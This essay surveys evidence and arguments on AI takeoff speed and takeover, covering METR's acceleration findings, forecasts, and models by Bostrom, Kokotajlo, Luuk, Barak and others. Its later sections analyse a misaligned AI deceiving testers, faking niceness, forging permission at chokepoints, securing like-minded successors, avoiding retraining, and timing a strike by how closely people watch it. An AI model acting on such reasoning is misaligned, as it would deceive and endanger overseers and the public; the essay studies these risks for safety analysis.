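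The need to learn from failures outside the laboratory may also limit how fast AI improves. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discuss this idea in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* A self-driving car or a travel-booking agent has to fail in real conditions before its makers can correct it. Collecting those failures takes time, and people may not want these systems to practise on them. The argument is stronger for AI that acts in the world than for AI that writes and tests code, where an experiment can be finished in minutes.

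### What outsiders saw at Anthropic

The best evidence on the real strength of the feedback is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the figure was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

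METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up at the time of the study, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It did not find AI doing the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers at Anthropic reported "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

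When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still see a single jump in ability with no change in the underlying rate. The unreleased models make that interpretation hard to defend.

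The report's main weakness is that outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the missing items, which someone would need to estimate *r* or σ. METR also warns that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so seeing it might not settle the matter.

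The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. The test scores give outsiders some evidence that progress roughly doubled, but outsiders have far less evidence for the 80 percent figure.

### Why doubling the pace may not start an explosion

If METR is right, AI must be multiplying Anthropic's effective research labour by much more than two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Progress comes from both better software and more training compute, so doubling its overall rate without speeding up compute growth requires software to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Software progress in turn depends on both research labour and experiments. If these two inputs matter equally and σ is 1, research labour has to rise by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten times, because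 faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate the gain at about twelve times.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. If the effect compounds, a simple extrapolation has superintelligence arriving within a year.

Tom Davidson, who has modelled takeoff for years, draws a narrower conclusion. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he sees strong new evidence that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence.

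His reason is that the feedback has several stages, and METR's findings are mostly about the first, in which more capable AI supplies more research labour. That stage is much stronger than he had thought. He also argues that a doubling of progress from labour alone rules out the strictest views of compute as a bottleneck. Such a doubling could not have happened in the example above with σ at 0.5. But a bottleneck could still appear later, when labour has grown another hundredfold. Some improvements might also work only in larger models, so researchers could not find them without larger training runs.

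Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions whether labour alone caused the speed-up. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. This research compute is separate from the compute used to train the final models, which METR had ruled out as the cause. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45. Doubling progress with labour alone then takes about 3.5 times as much labour, but if compute doubles too, twice the labour is enough. Allowing for the extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the speed-up below 50 percent.

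If Tadepalli is right, Davidson's argument against strict bottlenecks is also weaker. A laboratory that doubled its speed while buying many more computers for experiments might not have been able to do so without them. The next few doublings would then depend partly on how fast factories can make chips.

Even if the sceptics are right and progress never accelerates after AI takes over all AI research, Davidson notes that it would still run two to three times as fast as before. He does not think society could handle that pace.

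### What the companies say about themselves

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold when it observes *or expects* progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" reach this threshold. Cotra interpreted METR's report to mean that it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

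On 10 November Anthropic amended its filing for a sale of shares and declared the threshold met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The declaration is a forecast by people with excellent information, so it deserves some weight, but it is not a second observation of the speed-up that METR measured.

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its own AI progress, even though AI was writing most of the company's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One of its models had scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more compute and investment in the organization.

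Then, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported. Things may have changed within weeks, or the October index may have missed something. The phrase is also ambiguous. Cunningham and colleagues complain that some people use it for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, and others only for one that has fully automated the process. In the first sense, Kavukcuoglu's remark and the October report can both be true, because AI can contribute a lot to progress while the rate of progress stays the same, if ideas are getting harder to find.

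### Forecasts after November

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within days of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this as the point where a company would choose its AIs with no human researchers over the best human researchers with no AIs. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the member with the earliest forecast, had given only even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

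The group reached these dates by several methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027. Extending the trend in how much staff think AI helps them gives mid-2028. The full model gives February 2027 when restricted to runs that match METR's finding, and later dates when the runs must also match the smaller speed-up the group estimates for May 2026.

The agreement between these methods is less impressive than it looks, because most of them start from data about one company, and the group names METR's report as its biggest single source. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. In August, none of their forecasts gave this more than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. They looked for the fault in their model but reached no firm conclusion. It is reasonable to move the dates earlier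 after that surprise, but the new dates come from the same model that failed to predict it.

The group now puts the acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. But in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had earlier found that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they raised to 75 percent in July. Both could be true, since AI could be behind schedule on most tests but ahead of schedule at speeding up research, which matters more for takeoff.

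### Christiano's three years

In November 2026, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Forbes Australia reported the remark in an article on the Hinton Lectures. He worried that training rewards AI for getting high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the scoring.

This warning comes from the person who gave slow takeoff its best-known definition and who described in 2019 how AI could fail gradually. It is compatible with still expecting a slow takeoff, because it concerns when a takeover might happen, while the 2018 test concerns the shape of economic growth beforehand. Someone can expect years of visible, continuous progress and also think that most of those years have already passed.

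A four-year doubling of world output that ends by November 2029 would have to have started by November 2025. Growth since then has been ordinary, so the economy would have to grow by about 25 percent a year from now on to finish the doubling in time. Without such a boom, a takeover on Christiano's timetable would come before the test could classify the takeoff as slow, and factories, shops and wages might still look much as they do today.

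Gradual growth does not guarantee useful warning. A warning is useful only if people can recognize the danger, agree about it and act before the AI is too strong. If AI reached that point after three years of smooth improvement, a government that needed four years to pass a law would be too late, even if newspapers had reported every result.

### What a fast takeoff would change

Speed matters most for the next step, in which ability becomes unbeatable power, because it can turn a small lead into a large one. In the case where *r* is 2, a rival three months behind has software about two-thirds as good as the leader's when the leader completes its first doubling. By the time the leader has completed ten doublings, the rival has completed five and its software is 1/32 as good, although it is still three months behind. If *r* were 1, the rival's software would stay about 70 percent as good throughout.

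This calculation assumes that the rival cannot steal or copy the leader's discoveries, though Hanson and LeCun would expect it to. It also covers only software, and a lead there does not by itself give the leader an advantage in the wider world. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as finding better algorithms, from the broad ones that matter for the rest of the economy. AI could improve much faster at the narrow abilities than at the broad ones. METR's figures cannot rule this out because they come from well-specified tasks.

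A fast takeoff would produce a superintelligence, but a rapid catastrophe would require more than that. According to *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026), the AI must also have the necessary knowledge already or acquire it quickly, quickly use it to gain control over things that can do catastrophic damage, and soon misuse that control. If the missing knowledge had to come from slow physical experiments, the catastrophe could not happen until they were done, even if the AI's intelligence had grown quickly.

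A fast takeoff would leave less time to find and correct an AI's bad goals before they became dangerous, but it would not create those goals. Takeoff speed is also almost no help in predicting how far a disaster would spread or whether the survivors could rebuild, except that people who thought they had another twenty years to prepare would probably not have stored food.

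## Test whether a superintelligence would be unbeatable

An AI far more capable than people would still have to turn its ability into power over computers, factories and armies. Bostrom's 2014 book gives the best-known argument that it could, describing six skills at which a superintelligence might be vastly better than people: improving AI, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and making money. An AI that was good enough at improving AI could give itself the other five. It could then break into computers, pay or persuade people to work for it, and design weapons that nobody else had.

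The argument also depends on the AI having no equal, which Bostrom expects because of timing. If takeoff lasts a few days and the nearest competitor is some months behind, the leader will be superintelligent before anyone else's takeoff has started. If takeoff lasts decades, rivals have time to catch up, and Bostrom thinks a single winner is much less likely.

Kaj Sotala, in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), argues that an AI could cause a catastrophe with much less power than this. An AI with what Sotala calls a *major strategic advantage* might be unable to rule the world but could still do catastrophic harm, such as killing ten million people. The fictional Sable has about this much power when it releases its plague.

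A sudden collapse does not strictly require an unbeatable AI, but the later steps are harder to believe if the AI is weaker. Governments that survived its first strike could shut down data centres, distribute medicine and hunt for its copies. An AI that foresaw this would also have a reason to wait.

### Could a slow takeoff have a single winner?

Bostrom's timing argument is weaker if takeoff is slow. Kokotajlo (2019) tried to defend it for that case in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He imagined a takeoff like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster, and gave at least a 30 percent chance that one project or one AI would be able to take over the world during it.

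The evidence came from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. Kokotajlo guessed that the Germany of 1939, sent back to 1910, would have had about a 90 percent chance of beating the whole world. If a thirty-year lead was decisive then, and progress during takeoff is ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of four months to three years should be decisive. Technology companies often have leads of that size, and they may be able to keep their secrets long enough. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, and still took four years longer to build its own.

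In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a company has thirty secret ideas and its rival finds ten new ideas a year, the company is three years ahead. If the rival speeds up to a hundred ideas a year, the same thirty secrets give the company a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, it would need three hundred secrets.

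Whether it could find that many depends on where its ideas come from. Kokotajlo compares two projects to two cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If both projects keep all their discoveries secret, the distance between the cars grows, but the gap in time stays the same. The earlier calculation, in which a rival three months behind ended up with software 1/32 as good, describes this case. But if 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the gap in time shrinks dramatically.

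A commenter asked whether the lead in ideas might matter more than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo conceded that it might. Both probably matter. The lead in ideas determines how good a weapon the leader can design, but the leader must also build and use it before its rivals catch up. A three-month lead is little use to an AI whose plan requires a factory that takes a year to build. The leader would have even less time in AI Futures' 2026 scenario, where rivals are one month behind.

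Kokotajlo still believed that a short lead would probably be decisive and that such leads are common. But he no longer expected anyone to keep one through several years of takeoff, unless a single company did about 30 percent of the important research. The review also describes a way for a company to win without fighting the United States. After AI has taken over the company, the company uses AI-assisted lobbying and activism to gain control of the government from inside. A lead too small to win a war might be enough for this, because the company would gain control of the country's army and wouldn't have to defeat it.

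### What intelligence cannot supply by itself

Aaronson doubts that intelligence alone could get an AI everything it needs. Even a hostile AI with its own goals would need a stable power supply, robust connections to the physical world and probably human allies before it posed much of an existential threat.

Kokotajlo replied in the comments on Aaronson's post that an AI would of course need these things, but a clever one could get them fairly easily. It could play dumb, pretend to be nice, and use persuasion or hacking. Kokotajlo suspected the real disagreement was about how hard it would be for an AI to find people to help it.

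The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022) that even a large advantage in intelligence can add little to persuasive power. They point to the difficulty of talking a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. But people with ordinary brains have talked their way into control of whole countries. An AI also would not have to persuade everybody. It could approach thousands of people, work with the few who agreed, and let one of them act as its public face.

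Luuk offers a stronger reason for doubt, which is that persuasion gives an AI power only where one person's consent is enough. If two officials must approve an action separately, and each confirms the request through a different channel, an AI that fools only one of them cannot get the action approved. The AI's power therefore depends partly on how people have designed their institutions. Many institutions are badly designed, and companies have a commercial reason to remove approvals that slow their AI systems down.

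An AI also cannot reason its way to facts that depend on evidence nobody has gathered. Luuk argues that Archimedes, however brilliant, could never have discovered relativity because he lacked the mathematics and the measurements. Barak and Edelman likewise attribute the difference between Archimedes and Newton to the knowledge each inherited. The example is a good one, but a superintelligence would start with everything people have published, and nobody knows how much harm a much better mind could do with that alone.

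### Plans that take years

Taking over the world might require a long plan that involves founding companies, winning over politicians and hiding laboratories. Barak and Edelman argue that superior intelligence helps least with plans of this kind, which they compare to weather forecasts. An advanced computer model predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a simple rule does, but its advantage shrinks with each extra day until it does no better than the seasonal average. They expect the same in business and politics, because results there depend on large numbers of people who are hard to predict.

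More computing power would not entirely solve this. *The Power of Intelligence* considers a mind with unlimited memory and computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics, and points out that anything limiting this mind would also limit weaker ones. Even this mind could not calculate next year's weather from measurements nobody had taken.

Barak and Edelman cite data on Swedish men who had taken the army's entrance tests. The heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above. If the ability to process information were the key to leading a large organization, Barak and Edelman would expect its leaders to come from the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above average. These scores are some evidence about how companies choose their leaders, but little about superintelligence, because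 all the men were within the human range. A mind far outside that range might gain from intelligence in ways that no chief executive can.

The essay's most important point is that an AI with long-term goals, to take over, would have to beat both people and all the *short-term* AI helping them. Short-term AI does jobs whose results people can check, such as designing a bridge or finding a flaw in a program. Barak and Edelman imagine two companies with equally good AI engineers, one run by a person and the other by an AI, and they doubt that the AI boss would have much of an advantage.

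They also thought such an AI would be hard to train. In reinforcement learning, an AI tries many sequences of actions and learns from the ones that earn a reward. If every action has a 1 percent chance of leading to a dead end, about 37 percent of attempts get through a hundred actions, but only about one in 23,000 gets through a thousand. In 2022, the method had seen little success outside games. Developers have since used it to train agents that finish long programming jobs, so the obstacle is weaker than it looked, though a programming job is far shorter than a campaign to control the world.

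A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay doubted that AI would keep to short-term goals, and suggested that companies would push it towards longer-term ones themselves. If an AI that earns rewards for quick results learns to fake them, its owners will start judging it by results that take longer to appear. Another commenter, on Barak and Edelman's own blog, objected that an AI needs only one strategy that works, so the sceptics have to show that no such strategy exists.

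An AI could also prepare for the future without foreseeing events years ahead better than people can. Money, computers and trusted positions are useful in almost any future, so it could collect them first and decide later how to use them. Agent-5 in *AI 2027* gains power in roughly this way.

### Too weak, or outnumbered

The first AI to surpass people at nearly everything may still be unable to conquer them, a possibility Simon Lermen raised in the title of a March 2026 essay, *What if superintelligence is just weak?* But if AI keeps improving, a system that could do only limited damage might have an overwhelming successor twenty years later. That gap would greatly affect a forecast of sudden collapse, because people could study the weaker systems and learn to control them, unless the later ones were so different that the lessons no longer applied.

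The change from weak to strong could also be abrupt. In a January 2026 essay, *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*, Lermen imagines an AI that gains one IQ point a day but still goes fairly suddenly from sometimes outwitting people to reliably outwitting them.

A simple calculation shows one way this could happen. Suppose a takeover has twenty steps, and the AI has a 90 percent chance of succeeding at each. Its chance of completing all twenty is about 12 percent. If its chance at each step rises to 99 percent, its chance of completing them all rises to about 82 percent. But if defenders can force the AI to take two hundred steps instead of twenty, that chance falls back to about 13 percent.

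In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, Barak argues that the danger from a hostile AI depends on its power relative to others. With its estimated fifty or more nuclear bombs, North Korea might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. Barak accepts that humanity would be doomed if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy us. But if there were many, and the ones that served people had far more computing power, they could hold a hostile one in check.

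A commenter on Barak's essay replied that superintelligence might squeeze a century of technical progress into five years. Defenders would then have to counter every dangerous invention in time. If there were ten, and defenders had a 95 percent chance of stopping each, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one got through. Another commenter doubted that the defending AIs would be trustworthy, since companies that build AI in similar ways might all make the same mistake.

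Barak answered that safety was not guaranteed. The claim was only that people could keep hostile AIs at bay if friendly ones dominated them completely, as the United States dominates North Korea but not Russia. That demanding condition would not be met if one developer were far ahead and its AI were hostile, which is the case Bostrom had in mind.

### Luuk's conditions for a fast catastrophe

Luuk's requirement that an AI gain knowledge and control quickly is part of a list of six conditions for a fast catastrophe. "Fast" means anything from minutes to a couple of weeks, and "slow" means months to years. The conditions are:

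1. A superintelligent AI exists.
2. It either has all the knowledge it needs for a catastrophe or lacks some of it.
3. If it lacks some, it acquires the rest quickly.
4. It quickly turns its knowledge into control over something that can do catastrophic damage.
5. With enough knowledge and control, it is able to cause the catastrophe.
6. It quickly uses this ability to do harm.

If all of these conditions hold, a fast catastrophe follows. The fifth is true almost by definition, and Luuk assumes the sixth to study the others. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because a catastrophe might also happen by accident or by a slower path.

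An AI could meet the conditions by different routes. In what Luuk calls a "disaster waiting to happen", the means of destruction already exist, and the AI only has to get past whatever guards them. An AI taking a digital route learns what it needs and takes control entirely through computers. An AI taking a physical route has to invent something new, such as a pathogen or the microscopic machines in *AGI Ruin*, and test it in the real world. Luuk argues that this route usually fails at the third condition because experiments take too long.

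Bostrom anticipates this objection in his book, suggesting that a superintelligence could work out a great deal from very little evidence. Luuk answers with the example of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 but did not detect until 2012. Until then, they had a good theory but did not know whether it was true. An attacker, though, might not need as much proof as a physicist. It could act on a theory that was probably right, at the risk that a failed attack would give it away.

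### How much faster would a superintelligence find things out?

To put a number on the value of intelligence, Luuk treats research as a series of choices about which idea to test next. Let *b* be a researcher's skill at choosing, from 0 to 1, and let *r* be the share of the available ideas that would work. With probability *b*, the researcher picks the best idea. Otherwise the researcher picks at random and succeeds with probability *r*. So:

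chance that a test succeeds = *b* + (1 − *b*)*r*

If two researchers choose from the same ideas, and each test takes them equally long, the better one is faster by a factor of:

*M* = (*b*₁ + (1 − *b*₁)*r*) / (*b*₂ + (1 − *b*₂)*r*)

Suppose a superintelligence has a skill of 0.9 and an ordinary researcher has a skill of 0.1. If one idea in ten works, *M* is 0.91/0.19, or about 4.8. If one in a hundred works, *M* is 0.901/0.109, or about 8.3. As good ideas become rarer, *M* approaches 0.9/0.1, or 9, but never exceeds it. If every idea works, *M* is 1 and skill makes no difference.

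The limit of nine depends on setting the ordinary researcher's value at 0.1, and nobody has measured this number for human scientists. If it were 0.01, the limit would be 90. The formula therefore shows that the advantage has a limit, but not that the limit is low.

Luuk also ran a simulation in which agents search through a hundred real ideas, mixed in most settings with useless ones. An agent can test some ideas only after confirming others. A test takes 1 unit of time in the digital settings and 100 in the physical ones. Two settings include ten *chokepoints*, important tests that take much longer because the agent has to wait for permission. The table gives the average time over a hundred runs for an agent to make every improvement it can find.

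| Setting | Ordinary (*b* = 0.1) | Superintelligent (*b* = 0.9) | Perfect (*b* = 1) | Speed-up from ordinary to superintelligent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge already available, no useless ideas | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge already available, many useless ideas | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital with chokepoints | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
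| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| Physical with chokepoints | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

Luuk sees a dilemma for people who expect a fast takeoff. Intelligence gives a large advantage only when good ideas are hard to find, as the first two rows show. But in the physical world, hard problems also tend to need slow experiments, so a superintelligence nine times faster than people may still take years to solve them.

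A perfect chooser takes 902 units in the physical setting and 9.4 in the digital one, mainly because Luuk made physical tests a hundred times longer. The number of tests is more useful to know. In the physical setting, a perfect chooser needs about nine, one after another, which would take about nine months if each test took a month, or nine days if each took a day. The danger of the physical route therefore depends on how long the real experiments take and how many must happen in sequence, and someone would have to find that out separately for each kind of weapon.

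The model also leaves out several ways in which a superintelligence might save time. Tests never get faster, although Luuk concedes that better instruments could speed them up. Each test gives only a yes or a no, while a well-designed experiment can settle many questions at once. Agents test one idea at a time and never get better at choosing which to test. Luuk replies, correctly, that running tests in parallel does not help when each depends on the result of the last, but an AI might find a plan with fewer such tests. The simulation also has no rival AIs and no discoveries made by reasoning alone.

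The chokepoints slow the best agents most. In the digital setting, they make the superintelligent agent take about five times as long and the ordinary one only 1.6 times as long, because the superintelligent agent wasted so little time without them. Luuk concludes that governments should concentrate on limiting what AI systems can control and what dangerous knowledge they can reach. But no agent in the simulation can avoid a chokepoint, while a real AI might be able to forge the permission or find another way in.

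### Attack and defence in computer networks

As Luuk accepts, the digital route avoids the bottleneck because an AI can test ways to break into a system at computer speed. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's newest models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help, though no defenders were active. A simulated company is very different from a power grid with engineers watching it, but the result makes the hacking in these stories much easier to believe.

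In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects AI to automate attacks on every kind of system, including old software connected to critical infrastructure. He expects secrecy about how that software works to protect it much less than before.

AI is also improving the defence. Barak and Edelman predicted in 2022 that people with short-term AI might vastly expand the use of *formal verification*, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program has some property, such as never leaking a password. Such proofs used to take experts years, and the core of one small operating system, seL4, took researchers 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source software libraries.

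However, a proof covers only the property someone thought to specify, and it assumes that the hardware behaves as expected. It cannot stop an employee from giving away a password. Defenders also have to install the verified software, and hospitals and power companies often run the same machines for decades. So even if AI helped both sides equally, attackers could benefit sooner.

Superintelligence alone does not imply that an AI could take full control of every complex system. The AI would have to find a flaw that leads to full control, get the access and information needed to exploit it, and act before anyone responded. A locked valve that an engineer has to turn by hand, for example, has no software flaw to find. Some people assume that every complex system has a flaw that leads to full control and that a superintelligence would find it. Luuk agrees that, if this were true, restricting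 AI's access would be futile, and the only protection left would be to give AI safe goals.

### Could AI cancel nuclear retaliation?

A country with nuclear weapons can destroy its enemy's cities even if it is losing the war. Nobody has a decisive strategic advantage over such a country unless they can prevent this. An attacker with superior AI might try to find and destroy the weapons before launch, shoot down the missiles in flight, or disable the systems that give the order. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani considered these possibilities in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and concluded that AI was unlikely to end nuclear deterrence, since an attacker would need to be almost certain of success.

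Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks most light and radio waves, so hunters rely mainly on sound. AI could pick out fainter sounds and combine reports from many sensors, but the attacker would still have to spread those sensors across the oceans, and the other side could build quieter boats or send out decoys. The attacker would also have to find all the boats at about the same time. If ten were at sea and it had an independent 90 percent chance of destroying each, its chance of destroying all ten would be only about 35 percent. A single surviving American missile submarine could carry about twenty missiles, each with several warheads.

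The chances might not be independent. A new kind of sensor that revealed one submarine might reveal them all, giving the attacker close to a 90 percent chance against the whole fleet. This possibility is worth taking seriously because a superintelligence might be best at finding new methods of this kind. But the AI would have to build the sensors and test them at sea without alerting anyone, which is the kind of slow physical work Luuk describes.

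Missile defence has to be nearly perfect. Against 500 warheads, a system that stopped 99 percent would let through five on average, enough to destroy five cities. Missiles can also release decoys, and in space, with no air to slow it, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. AI might learn to tell decoys from warheads, but it would still need enough interceptors to hit the real ones, and other countries would probably notice the factories making those interceptors.

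An AI that hacked a nuclear state's command systems might not prevent retaliation, because nuclear states have prepared for the loss of their commanders. British submarines carry a handwritten letter from the prime minister, kept in a safe where hackers can't alter it, with instructions in case an attack has destroyed the government. Russia has a system known as Perimeter, designed to pass on the launch order if the country's leaders are dead. Cutting off communications could even trigger the retaliation the attacker was trying to prevent.

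These obstacles are very large for a state that wants to disarm another by force, but they may be less of a problem for an AI, which has other options. Governments can threaten retaliation only against an attacker they can identify, and if an AI secretly released a disease, they might have no target or the wrong one. Governments might also give an AI control of their weapons. In *AI 2027*, the AIs never have to hunt for submarines because both governments already trust them with their armed forces.

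An AI would have reason to fear a nuclear war as long as it depended on power stations and chip factories that the war would destroy. The threat would no longer deter it once it could do without them, or if it did not care about its own survival. If it wanted destruction instead of control, it would not need to prevent retaliation, because provoking a war between two nuclear powers could cause a nuclear winter without giving anyone a decisive advantage.

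## Ask who would start the destruction and why then

A superintelligence could be strong enough to defeat everyone yet never attack anyone. So anyone who forecasts sudden collapse has to say who would start the destruction, and why at that moment instead of a year earlier or not at all. In most published stories, the AI starts it. A government that feared a rival's AI could also start it, or people could blunder into a war that nobody had planned.

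### An AI that behaves well while it is weak

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book, describes a scenario in which machines get safer as they get smarter over a period of years. A driverless truck crashes and a military drone fires at civilians, but later versions make fewer such mistakes, and the people who predicted disaster look foolish. Researchers then test a far more general AI in a closed environment. It also behaves better as it becomes more intelligent, so they let it out, and it turns on them.

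An AI with hostile goals has reason to cooperate while people can switch it off, but not once they can't. Bostrom calls the switch from cooperation to attack the *treacherous turn*. If a friendly AI and a patient hostile one would both pass a safety test 99 times in 100, a pass gives researchers no evidence about which one they have built.

The turn can happen without a long deception. Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first the only way to do this is to be helpful, charming and profitable. Later the AI becomes clever enough to realize that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. It had no secret plan during the tests, so even a perfect lie detector would have found nothing. If a hostile AI expected its makers to give the next model similar goals, it could let them shut it down, or malfunction in a way that made them trust its successor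 more.

The argument is weaker if AIs start to deceive people before they are good at it. Developers release many models of increasing ability, and if the tendency to deceive grew gradually across them, people would probably notice it in the clumsier ones. In the comments on *Can the AI afford to wait*, one reader expects AIs to vary, with some trying to break out early even when that is irrational. Another replies that an AI with more than about a 5 percent chance of permanently disempowering humanity would probably behave quite rationally. Both could be right, in which case weaker AIs would make reckless attempts first, and people would get a warning before they faced an AI rational enough to wait.

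### Strike now or wait

Suppose an AI has a 30 percent chance of taking over if it strikes today, and an 80 percent chance if it strikes in a year. The danger of waiting is that people may find it out or replace it first. If the chance of that is 40 percent, then:

chance of success if it waits = 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 percent

Suppose an AI has a 30 percent chance of success if it strikes today and an 80 percent chance if it waits, provided it isn't discovered or replaced first. If the chance of discovery or replacement is 70 percent, waiting gives 0.3 × 0.8 = 24 percent, so the AI strikes today. If that chance is below 62.5 percent, it does better by waiting. These figures are invented, but they show that an AI's timing depends as much on how closely people are watching it as on how strong it is.

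The two cases also lead to different disasters. The AI that waits has a 40 percent chance of never attacking, but it usually wins if it does. The AI that strikes today fails seven times in ten, though a failed attack could still kill millions of people. Better detection can therefore make a takeover less likely but an attack more likely.

Secrecy matters even more over a longer period. Suppose the AI's chance of success rises to 95 percent after two years. If the risk of discovery is 40 percent a year, waiting two years gives it only a 34 percent chance, so it does best to attack after one year. If the risk is 10 percent a year, its chance is 72 percent after one year and 77 percent after two, so it keeps waiting. If people cannot detect the AI, it attacks later and with more force, as the fictional AIs do in the sudden scenarios.

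An AI that intended to kill people would have reasons to wait. If it depends on them to run its power stations and chip factories, it must replace them first. It also loses little by waiting if its position is secure. An AI with plans for the next million years gives up about a millionth of them by delaying for a year, so it would accept the delay for even a tiny improvement in its chance of success.

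An AI has reason to act early if it has rivals, because another AI with different goals might strike first. It also has reason to act early if it might soon be replaced or retrained. Companies replace their AIs often, and further training might change an AI's goals before it could act on them. But replacement is no loss if the successor has the same goals, as in Bostrom's example. Suppose that half of the 70 percent risk above is the risk of being replaced by a like-minded successor with the same 80 percent chance of success. The chance that the AI's goals win in the end is then (0.3 + 0.35) × 0.8, or 52 percent, so the AI can wait after all. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 secures a like-minded successor by designing Agent-5.

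Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* suggests that a misaligned AI's chance of gaining significant control of the future might rise drastically once it can do all AI research, because people would then lose oversight while AI systems gain power quickly. Before that point, its chance might be less than 1 percent.

In all these calculations, the AI gets nothing unless it takes over. If it could get half of what it wants through honest work, a 30 or even 48 percent chance of getting everything would be worse, and it would have no reason to attack. Whether a war starts could therefore depend on what people can offer the AI.

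### When a bargain fails

Most disputes between states never become wars, because fighting destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein (2025) asks whether the same would hold between people and AI systems of roughly equal power. Goldstein expects their goals to conflict because power and resources are limited and help with almost any goal.

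The model treats everything in dispute as a pot worth 1. Let *p* be the AI's chance of winning a war, and *d* the share of the pot that the war would destroy. Then:

what the AI can expect from war = *p*(1 − *d*)

what people can expect from war = (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

The two amounts add up to 1 − *d*, which is less than the whole pot. If each side has an even chance of winning and a war would destroy a fifth of the pot, each can expect 0.4 from fighting. Both sides would do better with any agreement that gives each of them more than 0.4.

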